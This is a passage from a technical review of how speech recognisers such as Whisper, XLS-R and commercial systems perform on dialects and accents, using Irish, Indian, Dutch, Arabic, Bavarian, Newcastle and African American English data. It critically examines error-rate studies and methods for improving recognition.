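More data helped in every language, but by very different amounts. With 200 hours of training data, Kinyarwanda had a higher error rate than Afrikaans had with one hour. Afrikaans probably needed less training because it is closely related to Dutch, which Whisper already handles. Error rates fell fastest below 50 hours, after which some languages kept improving and others levelled off. Assuming a constant reduction in error per doubling of data therefore probably overstates the benefit of large collections.

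### Equal hours, unequal results

Irish is a cleaner test case because it has no spoken standard that could dominate the training data. Its three main dialects are those of Ulster, Connacht and Munster. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same model, XLS-R, on 12 mixtures of the three. The smaller balanced set had 16 hours of read speech from each dialect and about 5 hours from non-native speakers. The larger one added 30 hours of spontaneous speech, mostly broadcast conversation, from each dialect. The table gives the WER, in per cent, for eight of the mixtures.

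| Training speech | Hours | Ulster speakers | Connacht speakers | Munster speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small balanced set | 53.5 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Ulster | 83.5 | 31.0 | 28.6 | 25.8 |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Connacht | 83.5 | 34.9 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Munster | 83.5 | 34.5 | 28.2 | 23.6 |
| Large balanced set | 143.5 | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
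| Large set without Ulster | 97.9 | 46.1 | 28.0 | 22.8 |
| Large set without Connacht | 96.7 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
| Large set without Munster | 97.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 35.8 |

Training data matters, since the WER for Ulster speakers rose from 26% to 46% when the training set had no Ulster speech. But with balanced data, the model still made more errors on Ulster speakers than on Munster speakers, 22% more with the small balanced set and 32% more with the large one. Even when the training set had 46 hours of Ulster speech and only 16 of Munster, the WER was 31.0% for Ulster speakers and 25.8% for Munster speakers.

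The results for Connacht suggest one reason. Connacht speakers gained about as much from 30 extra hours of Munster or Ulster speech as from 30 hours of their own dialect, and removing their dialect from the large set worsened their results by only 7 points, compared with 20 for Ulster and 16 for Munster. Connacht lies between the other two regions, and data from both evidently helps its speakers. Ulster speakers gained much less from Connacht or Munster speech than from their own. Because equal hours from each region would therefore give Ulster speakers less useful data, Lonergan and colleagues plan to collect extra Ulster speech.

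This cannot fully explain why Ulster still did worse when it had nearly three times as much training speech as Munster. The test may be part of the reason. All 12 systems were tested on the same 2.5 hours of speech, about 50 minutes per dialect. If the Ulster speakers in those recordings happened to be harder to understand, the dialects would rank in the same order every time. However, the group's earlier systems, which were built differently but also trained on balanced data, did best on Munster too.

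### Does a well-resourced relative help?

If lack of data were the whole problem, developers might make up for it with speech from a closely related language that has plenty. Dhasmana and colleagues tested this approach on Indian language varieties written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Their recordings come from VAANI, a collection for which more than 150,000 people described pictures in their own dialects.

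They began with an existing recogniser that had been pre-trained on untranscribed audio in 40 Indian languages and then fine-tuned on Hindi. Its WER on Hindi was 50%, which shows how hard the recordings are. Its average WER was 77% both on the eight test languages that were in its pre-training audio and on the 22 that were not. Pre-training on untranscribed audio in a language was evidently little help when the model had been fine-tuned only on Hindi.

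The researchers then fine-tuned another model, w2v-BERT, separately on a range of varieties, using one to seven hours of speech for each, and tested each version on all the other varieties. Error rates tended to be higher when the training and test varieties were further apart on the family tree, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was 0.33 over all varieties and 0.27 when the test variety was a dialect, so distance accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation. A model trained on Marwari, a dialect of Rajasthani, did well on Kumaoni, which belongs to a different branch and is spoken far away. A model trained on five hours of Magadhi often did better on other dialects than models trained on seven hours of Hindi or Marathi.

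Dhasmana and colleagues found that the error rate correlated more weakly with whether the training variety was a dialect (−0.20) than with distance in the family tree (0.27). These correlations do not support their conclusion that training on some dialect, even a different one, predicts success on dialects better than closeness in the family tree does.

Their more direct evidence comes from three dialects on which they compared training with and without a better-resourced relative.

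| Test dialect | Training speech | Hours | WER (%) | CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaipuri | Marwari and standard Rajasthani | 16.8 | 30.9 | 15.1 |
| Jaipuri | Marwari only | 7.2 | 30.1 | 16.2 |
| Thethi | Dialects and larger languages of the Bihari group | 50.6 | 41.2 | 13.2 |
| Thethi | Dialects only | 15.6 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| Haryanvi | Hindi and two dialects | 101.7 | 93.0 | 145.2 |
| Haryanvi | The two dialects only | 1.7 | 51.3 | 26.7 |

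The dramatic Haryanvi result is less believable than the other two, because a character error rate (CER) of 145% means that the model wrote far more text than people had spoken. The older recogniser, fine-tuned on Hindi alone, had a WER of 77% on Haryanvi, so Hindi data cannot be the only reason for the 93%. The training run probably failed. Adding 10 hours of Jaipuri speech or 35 hours of Thethi speech brought little or no benefit, lowering the CER slightly but not the WER.

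One reason may be that data from a related standard language also teaches a model to write that language. On Garhwali, a Himalayan variety, a recogniser fine-tuned on Hindi kept 4% of the words that a Hindi spelling checker flagged and replaced 37% with Hindi words. A model fine-tuned on Garhwali kept 35% and replaced 23%, but its word error rate was still 49%.

### Regional speakers of Dutch

In a language with plenty of data, regional differences can be small. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine company systems and three of their own models on speakers from four regions of the Netherlands and four of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The speakers read texts aloud and talked to a machine, so the test mostly measures how well the systems recognize standard Dutch spoken with a regional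 accent, rather than dialect.

Among Dutch children and teenagers, no region did much worse than the others, and the differences in Flanders were also small. Among older people, the systems recognised those from the southern edge of the Netherlands worst. On read speech, all 12 systems did statistically significantly worse on them than on older people from the northern edge, the best-recognised older group. Teenagers from the same southern region had no comparable disadvantage. A shortage of recordings from the south would probably affect both age groups, so a stronger accent among older speakers is a more likely cause, though the researchers did not test this. Being a non-native speaker mattered much more than region, with gaps of up to 41 points.

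Zhang and colleagues infer that ordinary training data already covers regional variation well. That is plausible, but they could not check it for most of the company systems, whose training data is not public. They trained their own three models on 425 hours of Dutch from the Netherlands and 266 hours of Flemish. The simplest model had a WER of 19.5% on Dutch telephone calls and 22.8% on Flemish ones, and 5.9% and 6.7% on broadcast news. Its error rate was therefore 14% to 17% higher on Flemish, which had about two thirds as much training data. The Patois formula would predict about 13%, but the close match may be a coincidence, since the models learned from both varieties together.

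### Larger systems have not closed the gap

If dialect gaps depended on the total amount of training data, they should shrink as companies train larger systems. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this on English, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight datasets of different accents. The systems were consistently accurate on mainstream US English, but the gap for minority accents did not reliably shrink. For some accents, the WER rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of a system to the next.

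Updates can also make a system worse for almost everyone. When Zhang and colleagues retested Microsoft's Dutch recogniser in July 2025, its error rate was higher than in June 2024 in 19 of 20 comparisons.

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, found a similar pattern within families of models. Larger or better-trained versions had lower error rates overall, but the harm to accuracy from the two dialect features in the study did not consistently shrink.

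A lack of data could still be the cause, because a larger training set may contain hardly any more dialect speech than a smaller one. But these results show that developers cannot rely on making training sets larger overall to fix the problem.

### Published hours and errors in Arabic

Researchers have counted the hours of public data for each Arabic dialect, but it is hard to tell how those hours affect error rates, because the rates depend heavily on the test. For *Bulbul*, Ashraf, Alansari and colleagues (2026) recorded people from 11 Arab countries reading sentences in their own dialect, and some of the same people reading Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and Classical Arabic. The best model, the largest LLM-based one from Omnilingual, had a WER of 42% on the dialects and 13% on the formal texts. All the recordings were read speech, so neither telephone lines nor conversational style can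 account for this difference, though the formal sentences were longer and came from fewer speakers.

The table compares that model's results on Bulbul with its results on Arab Voices, alongside the transcribed hours that Sullivan and colleagues found.

| Country | Public hours of transcribed dialect speech | WER on Arab Voices (%) | WER on Bulbul (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 438 | 53.5 (Hijazi), 60.2 (Najdi) | 19.6 |
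| Morocco | 54, from 13 hours of audio | 103.8 | 45.3 |
| Egypt | About 43 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Yemen | 5 | 35.5 (Ta'izzi-Adeni), 40.4 (Sanaani) | 54.5 |

On Bulbul, Saudi speech has by far the most public data and the lowest error rate, while Yemeni speech has the least data and the highest error rate. On Arab Voices, the Yemeni dialects do better than the Saudi ones despite having about a hundredth of the hours. Noisy Saudi broadcasts probably explain much of the reversal. Bulbul's results are also distorted. Speakers from seven countries, including Egypt and Morocco, used a "white dialect", a neutral form that mixes in widely understood MSA and avoids local words. Palestinian speech had the lowest WER, 18%, which Ashraf and colleagues attribute to a narrow range of topics.

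The public hours also differ from the hours developers used to train these models. OpenAI has not published Whisper's training data, and Omnilingual's developers made recordings of their own. A company's private data may cover a dialect well even if no public corpus exists, and developers may not have trained on a large corpus that is public. A proper test would be to train one model on known amounts of each dialect and score it on similar recordings, as Lonergan and colleagues did for Irish.

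### Why transcribed dialect speech is scarce

Some dialects have many hours of recorded speech. *ADI-20* (2025), a dataset for training programs to identify Arabic dialects, contains 3,557 hours of audio in 20 varieties, with at least 53 hours of training audio for each. Its 271 hours of Bahraini training speech came entirely from YouTube. Some varieties, including those of Somalia and Eritrea, remain hard to find even on YouTube. But training a speech recogniser usually requires a transcript of each recording, not just the label that a dialect-identification program needs.

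Transcribing dialect speech takes a lot of work because someone who knows the dialect has to listen to every sentence. VAANI contains more than 150,000 hours of Indian speech, and only about 10% of it is transcribed. Teams can avoid transcription by asking people to read prepared sentences, but this also takes work. For Bulbul, 275 people recorded about 72 hours in 16 months, or about 16 minutes each. The organisers first had to find dialect sentences in earlier datasets, on social media and in private chats whose owners gave permission, and remove personal details. Native speakers also reviewed recordings. Saudi volunteers received an hour of volunteering credit for every ten minutes of audio. Bulbul has less than an hour of Sudanese dialect because too few Sudanese speakers were available.

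Broadcasters would be a cheaper source, but they mostly use the standard language. MGB-2 is a collection of 1,148 hours of Arabic television. Sullivan and colleagues estimated from its transcripts that only about 1% of the utterances, or 11 hours, were mostly dialect. Swiss broadcasters do use dialect, but their subtitles are in Standard German.

Licences limit what researchers can do with the speech that does have transcripts. Sullivan and colleagues could not redistribute the recordings in their benchmark, so they published programs that rebuild it for anyone who has obtained each corpus. Ashraf and colleagues release Bulbul only on request and only for non-commercial research, so companies cannot use it to improve their products.

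Missing or inconsistent labels make some of the remaining data less useful. A country label in an Arabic corpus can mean either where the speaker comes from or where the recording took place. One Saudi podcast collection does not label dialects precisely enough to be used in a dialect test. Lonergan and colleagues ran their Irish recognisers without a language model because the available Irish texts had no dialect labels, so a model trained on them might have favoured one dialect without anyone knowing which.

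Developers also discard dialect text they already have. Mojarad and Tang cite a finding that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in open collections for training language models. Common quality filters remove it more often than they remove mainstream American English, which leaves even less for the language models that many recognisers now use to produce transcripts.

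## Which features of a dialect do recognisers get wrong?

Pronunciation causes most recogniser errors on dialects, because nearly every sentence contains differences in sound. Dialect words and grammar are more likely to cause an error each time they occur, but they occur much less often. Recognisers also sometimes mistake a dialect or accent for another language and write the whole transcript in that language.

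### Bedtime stories from Bavaria

*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) presents Betthupferl, a test set built from children's stories aired by the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. It contains four hours of Franconian, Bavarian and Swabian, read by 19 professional speakers, and half an hour of Standard German from the same series. Of the Whisper, XLS-R and MMS models tested, Whisper large-v3 did best. Its word error rate against Standard German text was 31% on the dialects and 9% on Standard German, and its character error rate was 16% and 3%.

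Each dialect sentence has two transcripts, one that spells the dialect roughly as it sounds and one that gives a close Standard German version. A linguist compared the two for one story per region, about 4,200 words in all, and noted how each word differed. The researchers then checked what Whisper large-v3 wrote for these words.

| Difference between the dialect and Standard German | Share of words (%) | Whisper matched the Standard German text (%) | Whisper wrote an acceptable alternative (%) | Whisper made an error (%) |
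|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 86 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound or word ending | 47 | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Words split or joined differently | 4 | 54 | 10 | 36 |
| Article before a name | 3 | 10 | 77 | 13 |
| Choice of word | 2 | 8 | 30 | 63 |
| Verb phrase | 1 | 13 | 23 | 63 |
| Word order | 1 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Pronoun dropped or merged | Under 1 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Possessive | Under 1 | 0 | 57 | 43 |
| Other | 1 | 27 | 47 | 27 |

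Multiplying each share of words by its error rate shows roughly where the errors come from. Differences in sound or ending produce about 9 errors per 100 words (47 × 0.20), half of the total of about 18. Words that are the same in both transcripts produce 4 or 5. Whisper got 63% of the dialect's own word choices wrong, but these words are so rare that they add only about one error per 100 words. The figures are approximate because the shares are rounded and a word can differ in more than one way. The 63% for word choice is based on only about 80 words, and the rates for verb phrases and possessives on even fewer.

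The same calculation gives about 9 acceptable alternatives per 100 words, so about a third of Whisper's differences from the reference were harmless. Akeret put the share at nearly half for Swiss German.

Whisper's transcript of one sentence from Middle Franconia differs from the Standard German version in several ways. In the sentence, a character orders everyone to spread out and look for Mathilda's coin. Whisper wrote *Ausschwärmer* ("swarmers") for *ausschwärmen* ("spread out") and turned the word for "search" into *Lesung* ("reading"). It also kept the dialect's *der Mathilda ihr Geldstück* (literally "the Mathilda her coin") where the Standard German version has *Mathildas Geldstück*. This raises its WER, although many Germans would say it informally.

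Word boundaries are a larger problem than the table suggests. Blaschke and colleagues attributed 27% of Whisper's errors to unrecognised word boundaries, but words that the dialect splits or joins differently from the standard account for only about 8% of the errors in the calculation above. Whisper must often have misplaced boundaries between words that the dialect and the standard divide in the same way. Unfamiliar word endings may make these boundaries harder to detect.

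Three native speakers of German also rated Whisper's output for 612 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 3.9 for preserved meaning and 3.7 for fluency. Whisper's Swiss German transcripts received higher ratings, about 4.4, in the study by Dolev and colleagues at a similar WER, though the raters and texts differed.

Sentences with a higher WER tended to get lower ratings, but the rank correlation was only moderate, at −0.57 for meaning and −0.59 for fluency (−1 would mean that a higher WER always went with a lower rating). CER did no better. The raters did not fully agree with one another (a correlation of about 0.75), so no automatic score could have matched all of them. WER therefore gives a reasonable estimate of quality across many sentences but a poor one for a single sentence.

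### Vowels and local words in Newcastle

Serditova and Tang (2026) found a similar ranking for English with a different method. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, they used Rev AI, a commercial recogniser, to transcribe interviews with 83 people from the Newcastle area. They chose it because it had done best of four systems on these interviews, with a WER of 32%. Two phoneticians then listened to the recordings and sorted 3,005 errors that they could trace to a feature of the dialect.

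| Kind of error | Share (%) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 60.8 | "like" became "lake", "bottom" became "bump" |
| Vocabulary | 19.6 | "aye" ("yes"), "nowt" ("nothing") and "bairn" ("child") came out wrong |
| Dialect form replaced by the standard one | 9.8 | "me life" became "my life" |
| Grammar | 7.8 | "gan" ("go") became "gun", "I says" became "I said" |
| Spelling | 0.7 | "maths" became "math" |

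The remaining 1.3% were lost plural endings, which the researchers could not link to the dialect.

Vowels caused most of the pronunciation errors. In Newcastle, the vowel of "say" can lack its usual glide, and Rev AI often transcribed the word as "see". Serditova and Tang measured the vowels of 12 speakers and found that those with the most such errors tended to have the most regional vowels. The match was loose, since two women of the same age and background had similar vowels, but the recogniser made one error on one woman's speech and five on the other's. Vowels are also a leading cause of errors on Appalachian English. According to *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked vowel changes in the American South, accounted for 50.2% of the errors on Southern speakers.

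The vocabulary errors come from a few very common words. "Aye" alone accounts for about a third of them. Another 13% are place names such as Sunderland and Gateshead. People with a standard accent use these names too, so the errors may reflect the system's poor coverage of the region more than its handling of the dialect.

The grammar category is smaller than it should be because the researchers counted cases like "me life" separately when the meaning stayed the same. More than half of those replacements involved pronouns.

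These percentages also don't measure how likely each feature is to cause an error. Serditova and Tang counted the errors but not the times that Rev AI got the same feature right, so a feature may rank high only because people use it often. They had no comparison group of speakers with a standard accent, for whom Rev AI would have made some of the same mistakes.

### Why Whisper leans towards the standard

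Suppose a Newcastle speaker says "wor", the local word for "our", and the sound fits "wor" twice as well as "our". If "our" is 50 times as common in that context in the training text, the combined odds are 25 to 1 in favour of "our". The effect is much the same in Whisper, although its decoder does not calculate the fit to the sound and the likelihood of the word separately. A CTC model without a language model is more likely to write something close to "wor".

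Blaschke and colleagues measured this difference on Betthupferl by scoring every output against both the dialect transcript and the Standard German one. Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German text. The larger of the two XLS-R models, which are CTC models, had a character error rate of 26% against the dialect transcripts and 33% against the Standard German ones, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on Standard German. Its word error rate was about the same against both.

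Whisper seems to replace dialect words mainly with standard words that sound similar, and much less often with standard words that mean the same. It matched the Standard German text for 75% of words that differed in sound or ending, but for only 8% of words where the dialect used a different word. It also kept most of the dialect's word order and its articles before names, which are often acceptable in informal German. Its transcripts therefore have standard spelling, much of the speaker's grammar, and plausible but wrong words where the vocabulary is local. Whisper turbo, which has a much smaller decoder, did almost as well as the full model.

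The decoder is probably not the only cause, because Whisper learned from subtitles, whereas XLS-R and MMS did not. Betthupferl cannot separate the effect of the training text from that of the decoder. The two models with the same encoder in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* do not settle the question either, because their nearly equal error rates can hide different kinds of error, and nobody has scored such a pair against both dialect and standard transcripts.

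### Sound and grammar in African American English

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) attributed recognisers' errors on African American English mainly to pronunciation. They tested the commercial recognisers of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

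The researchers first checked whether vocabulary or grammar could explain the gap. Between 98% and 99% of the words that each group used appeared somewhere in each system's output, so missing vocabulary was not the cause. They then measured how predictable the sentences were to public language models of the time, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable next words at each point. For a transcript of N words,

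perplexity = exp(−(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log P(wordᵢ | all earlier words)), summed over i = 2 … N

A lower perplexity means more predictable text. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 on the Black speakers' sentences and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' sentences should have been slightly easier, perhaps because they contained fewer different words. But some constructions were much harder. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

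To isolate pronunciation, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of short phrases with identical words, such as "and then a lot of the", each spoken by a Black person and a white person of the same gender and similar age. The average WER across the five systems was 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. The researchers concluded that the gap came from the acoustic models, the parts that interpret sound, probably because developers had trained them on too little Black speech.

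The phrase test is good evidence that pronunciation alone can double an error rate, but weak evidence that grammar does no harm, because phrases that both groups said word for word will seldom contain grammar that only one group uses. The gap between the groups was also smaller on the phrases (10 percentage points) than on the full recordings (16). Grammar may explain some of that difference, although short, common phrases are also easier to recognise.

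In November 2026, Mojarad and Tang measured one pronunciation feature and one grammatical feature. The first was the loss of a final consonant, as when "test" sounds like "tes". The second was the null copula, the absence of "is" or "are" in sentences like "she happy". They used 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 people in a collection of interviews with African Americans. Each stretch contained a word that could lose its last consonant, a place where "is" or "are" could be missing, or both. They compared speech with and without each feature, allowing for differences between speakers, age groups and genders.

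They ran five recognisers as released. Two were Kaldi systems, an older design with separate acoustic and language models. The others were two wav2vec 2.0 models and the smallest English-only Whisper model. In the table, an odds ratio of 2 means the odds of getting the word right were twice as high when the speaker pronounced the final consonant.

| Recogniser | Overall WER (%) | Added WER when "is" or "are" is missing (points) | Odds ratio for the word with the final consonant | Added WER when a final consonant is missing (points) |
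|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny.en | 28.5 | 11.7 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1 | 13.0 | 1.56 | 2.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9 | 11.1 | 1.93 | 1.7 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training | 55.3 | 13.6 | 2.16 | 0.3 |
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4 | 9.7 | 2.14 | 0.8 |

A missing "is" or "are" raised the word error rate by 10 to 14 points in every system. A missing consonant made the word harder to recognise but hardly changed the score for the whole stretch of speech, and the effect was statistically significant only for wav2vec 2.0 large.

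In the full data, the effects of the two features added up, with no sign that they reinforced each other, although the margins of error allow a combined effect up to about 8 points smaller or 4 points larger than the sum. The researchers had suspected reinforcement because an error on one word can cause an error on the next. A missing verb did seem to affect other words, since in all five systems it lowered the odds of correctly recognising consonant-cluster words elsewhere in the same stretch of speech.

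The size of the grammatical effect is uncertain. Leaving out "is" shortens the reference transcript, which raises the WER even if the system makes the same number of errors. One error gives a WER of 33% in "she happy today" and 25% in "she is happy today". Mojarad and Tang also took many of their examples with the verb from different parts of the collection than those without it. These parts were recorded in different places and decades, so sound quality may account for part of the difference.

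The pronunciation effect could be larger or smaller than measured. The software that labelled whether speakers had dropped the consonant agreed with one human coder on 64% of words and with the other on only 41%, while the two coders agreed on 60%. Wrong labels mix words that have the consonant with words that lack it, so the true effect may be larger. But the wav2vec models sometimes output "tes" when the speaker said "tes", and this counted as an error because the transcripts use standard spelling, so the true effect may also be smaller. These models were trained on read audiobooks and used no language model, so their output stayed close to the sound, as the CTC models' output did on German dialects.

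The two studies are compatible, given how often each feature occurs. In a sample that Koenecke and colleagues coded by hand, recordings averaged 47 words, with 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical ones. A missing verb can cause more errors each time it occurs, even though pronunciation causes more errors overall. Mojarad and Tang could not test this, because they chose only speech in which one of their two features could occur. They also did not test any LLM-based recogniser or large version of Whisper, so the effect of a missing verb on current systems is unknown.

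### When the recogniser picks the wrong language

If the user does not specify a language, Whisper first identifies it from the audio and writes a marker for it, then transcribes in that language. A wrong marker can therefore ruin the transcript. In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026) measured how often Whisper small identified English correctly, using 1,000 recordings for each accent.

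| Accent | Identified as English (%) |
|---|---|
| Midwestern US | 100 |
| England | 98.2 |
| Liverpool | 97.0 |
| Scottish | 96.8 |
| Welsh | 91.8 |
| Southern African | 83.1 |
| Singaporean | 75.2 |
| Filipino | 74.5 |
| Malaysian | 61.4 |

Differences of a point or two mean little here, since some of the accent labels are as vague as "low" or "demure", but the drop for South-East Asian speakers is much too large to dismiss for that reason. The recordings are mostly of people reading aloud, so accent alone, without dialect words or grammar, was enough to cause errors.

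Some Chinese varieties fared even worse. Whisper small identified mainland Mandarin as Chinese in 91% of recordings, but Pu-Xian and Min Dong, two varieties from Fujian in south-eastern China, in only about 11% and 10%. Mandarin speakers cannot understand either variety without learning it, and Whisper has no label for either, so any label it chose would have fitted poorly.

To find out what these mistakes cost, the researchers replaced Whisper's language detection with a small classifier of their own and left the rest of the system unchanged. They tested it on English, Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Hindi. The share of recordings that Whisper large-v3 assigned to the right language rose from 80% to 98%, and its WER fell from 40.4% to 28.6%. If the correctly identified recordings had a WER of about 28.6% all along, the others must have averaged

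(40.4 − 0.80 × 28.6) / 0.20 ≈ 88%

which means that nearly every word was wrong. For Whisper small the WER fell from 139% to 32%, but the first figure is hard to interpret. It may include runaway output, and a Chinese sentence written without spaces can count as a single word, so a wrong transcript in the Latin alphabet could score many hundreds of per cent. The researchers also chose languages that systems easily confuse, so the average user would see fewer of these failures.

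They also tested Whisper small in a hotel scenario, in which participants asked the front desk for items. It transcribed 59 of 595 English requests from Singapore in the wrong language, and 148 of 300 Mandarin requests from south-eastern China. It turned one participant's English into a string of Malay or Indonesian words, mostly "seorang" ("a person") repeated. Whispering can make the language even harder to identify. In *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition* (2025), the system mistook Singaporeans' whispered English for Malay in more than 90% of cases. The same speakers' normal speech had nearly twice the WER of American speech, although both groups read identical texts in the same conditions.

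Many published error rates don't reflect language misidentification, because evaluators tell the recogniser which language to expect. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) reports that Whisper misidentifies Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, almost every time unless the user sets the language, so a meaningful WER requires setting it. Blaschke and colleagues set the language to German for Betthupferl, as researchers usually do for Swiss German. The 31% WER on the Bavarian stories therefore applies when the user or app selects German, and it could be higher when Whisper has to detect the language.

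## Which methods make recognition of dialects better?

Training on transcribed dialect speech improves recognition most in published tests, but it often helps more with dialects that were already easier to recognize. Training one model on many dialects together usually narrows the differences in accuracy between them, partly because the model does worse on dialects with plenty of data. Most researchers test on recordings from the same collections they trained on, so these methods would probably help less with speech from a new source.

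### Pretraining on many dialects

Djanibekov, Toyin and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition*, pretrained three versions of the Arabic model ArTST on speech without transcripts. One was trained on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), one on MSA and dialects, and one on MSA, dialects and other languages.

Adding dialects to the pretraining data did not harm recognition of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). After fine-tuning on the MGB-2 television collection, the word error rate (WER) was 12.4% with the dialects and 12.8% without them. The table shows the effect on each dialect after further fine-tuning on that dialect.

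| Test speech | WER, pretrained on MSA (%) | WER, pretrained on MSA and dialects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian videos (MGB-3) | 37.1 | 33.2 |
| Moroccan videos (MGB-5) | 49.4 | 48.9 |
| Saudi broadcasts (SADA) | 39.2 | 29.9 |
| Average of ten dialects in MASC, a YouTube corpus | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The Egyptian result improved more than the Moroccan one, probably because the pretraining audio contained far more Egyptian speech. The large Saudi gain may come partly from the model learning the sound of the SADA programmes, since the pretraining audio included SADA. On Saudi speech from MASC, the WER barely changed, from 27.4% to 27.3%.

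Pretraining on dialects helped more when the models were not fine-tuned on dialects. When they were fine-tuned only on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the average word error rate on the ten MASC dialects was 55% with MSA pretraining and 49% with dialect pretraining. About a third of that gain depends on a Jordanian figure that is identical to the Saudi one and may be a copying error.

The researchers also tested three dialects that they had left out of fine-tuning altogether.

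| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Algerian WER (%) | Sudanese WER (%) | Yemeni WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | MSA | 73.2 | 69.2 | 41.6 |
| MSA and dialects | MSA | 70.8 | 69.3 | 39.5 |
| MSA and dialects | MSA and 11 other dialects | 45.2 | 40.7 | 33.1 |

Dialect pretraining lowered the word error rate by about 2 points at most, while adding transcribed speech from other dialects lowered it by a further 6 to 29 points. The test speech and much of the training speech come from MASC, so the results cover new dialects but not a new kind of recording.

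Adding other languages to the fine-tuning data made ArTST less accurate, especially on dialects. Djanibekov and colleagues fine-tuned its third version on Arabic together with about 2,700 hours of English, French and Spanish, nearly twice the hours of Arabic. Compared with the version with Arabic dialects only, error rates rose by 4 to 16 points on dialects, while WER on MSA rose from 12.5% to 13.0%. A smaller share of speech in other languages might do less harm, but they did not test one.

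The same model was the best on speech that mixes languages. Its WER on Egyptian Arabic mixed with English was 27.4%, compared with 33.7% for the Arabic-only model. On Tunisian Arabic mixed with French, its WER was 36.7%, compared with 43.6% for the Arabic-only model. Developers therefore have to weigh how often their users switch languages against how well the model must handle dialect without switching.

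Pretraining on a large amount of speech in one dialect may not help. Bär, De Marco and Labaka (2025), in *Swiss German Speech Translation and the Curse of Multidialectality*, continued the pretraining of XLS-R on 1,208 hours of debates from the Zurich city parliament. After fine-tuning, the model's average word error rate over five Swiss German tests was 19.9%, compared with 19.1% without the extra pretraining. They suspect the recordings were poor and the model adapted too closely to the Zurich dialect.

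### Automatic transcripts in bulk

Developers can also train a model on transcripts that a recogniser has produced, even though they contain mistakes. Salhab, Abusheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Munsit at NADI 2025 Shared Task 2*, trained a CTC model in this way on 15,000 hours of MSA and dialect speech. They then fine-tuned it on 3,000 of those hours, which had passed a quality filter and excluded news programmes, and on the human transcripts in Casablanca, the collection of television drama from eight countries. Their system won a 2025 contest in recognising those eight dialects, which was scored against transcripts that the entrants could not see.

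| Country | Winner's WER (%) | Runner-up's WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| Egypt | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| Palestine | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 22.7 | 29.4 |
| Morocco | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| Yemen | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Algeria | 53.6 | 53.7 |
| Mauritania | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.5 |

The winner was ahead by 5 to 7 points on the four easiest dialects and by 2 points or less on Yemeni and Algerian, but it was behind on Moroccan and Mauritanian. It lowered the average error rate without improving recognition of the hardest dialects. One likely reason is that automatic transcripts are least accurate for the dialects that recognisers already handle badly, and a quality filter may remove much of that speech.

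### Fine-tuning on a few hours

In *ASR Models for Traditional Emirati Arabic*, AlBlooki, Inui and Shehata fine-tuned five models on about four hours of speech from a heritage programme with a matching book.

| Model | WER before fine-tuning (%) | WER after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMS | 67.2 | 41.0 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, already adapted to Emirati | 46.5 | 44.3 |
| XLS-R | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Whisper medium | 86.1 | 88.6 |
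| Whisper small | 93.1 | 100.0 |

After fine-tuning on recordings of Emirati speech, MMS made about 40% fewer errors, but the recordings have only one speaker. The model learned his voice along with the dialect, so the improvement might be much smaller for other Emiratis. The researchers also appear to have tested the model on the whole collection before fine-tuning but on only a tenth of it, about 24 minutes, afterward.

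Whisper may have failed for a technical reason. The 102 recordings last about 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, and Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time. If the researchers did not divide the recordings, Whisper would have transcribed only about a fifth of the speech. The missing text alone would then produce a character error rate of nearly 80%, close to the 72% to 81% that the Whisper models scored. The study is therefore weak evidence that Whisper cannot learn Emirati from four hours of speech.

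Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Whisper small on Gulf, Levantine, Iraqi, Egyptian and Maghrebi speech from MASC. They used at most 20 hours per dialect, about 13 of them for training. The average WER was 84% when they fine-tuned the model on MSA first and 87% without this step.

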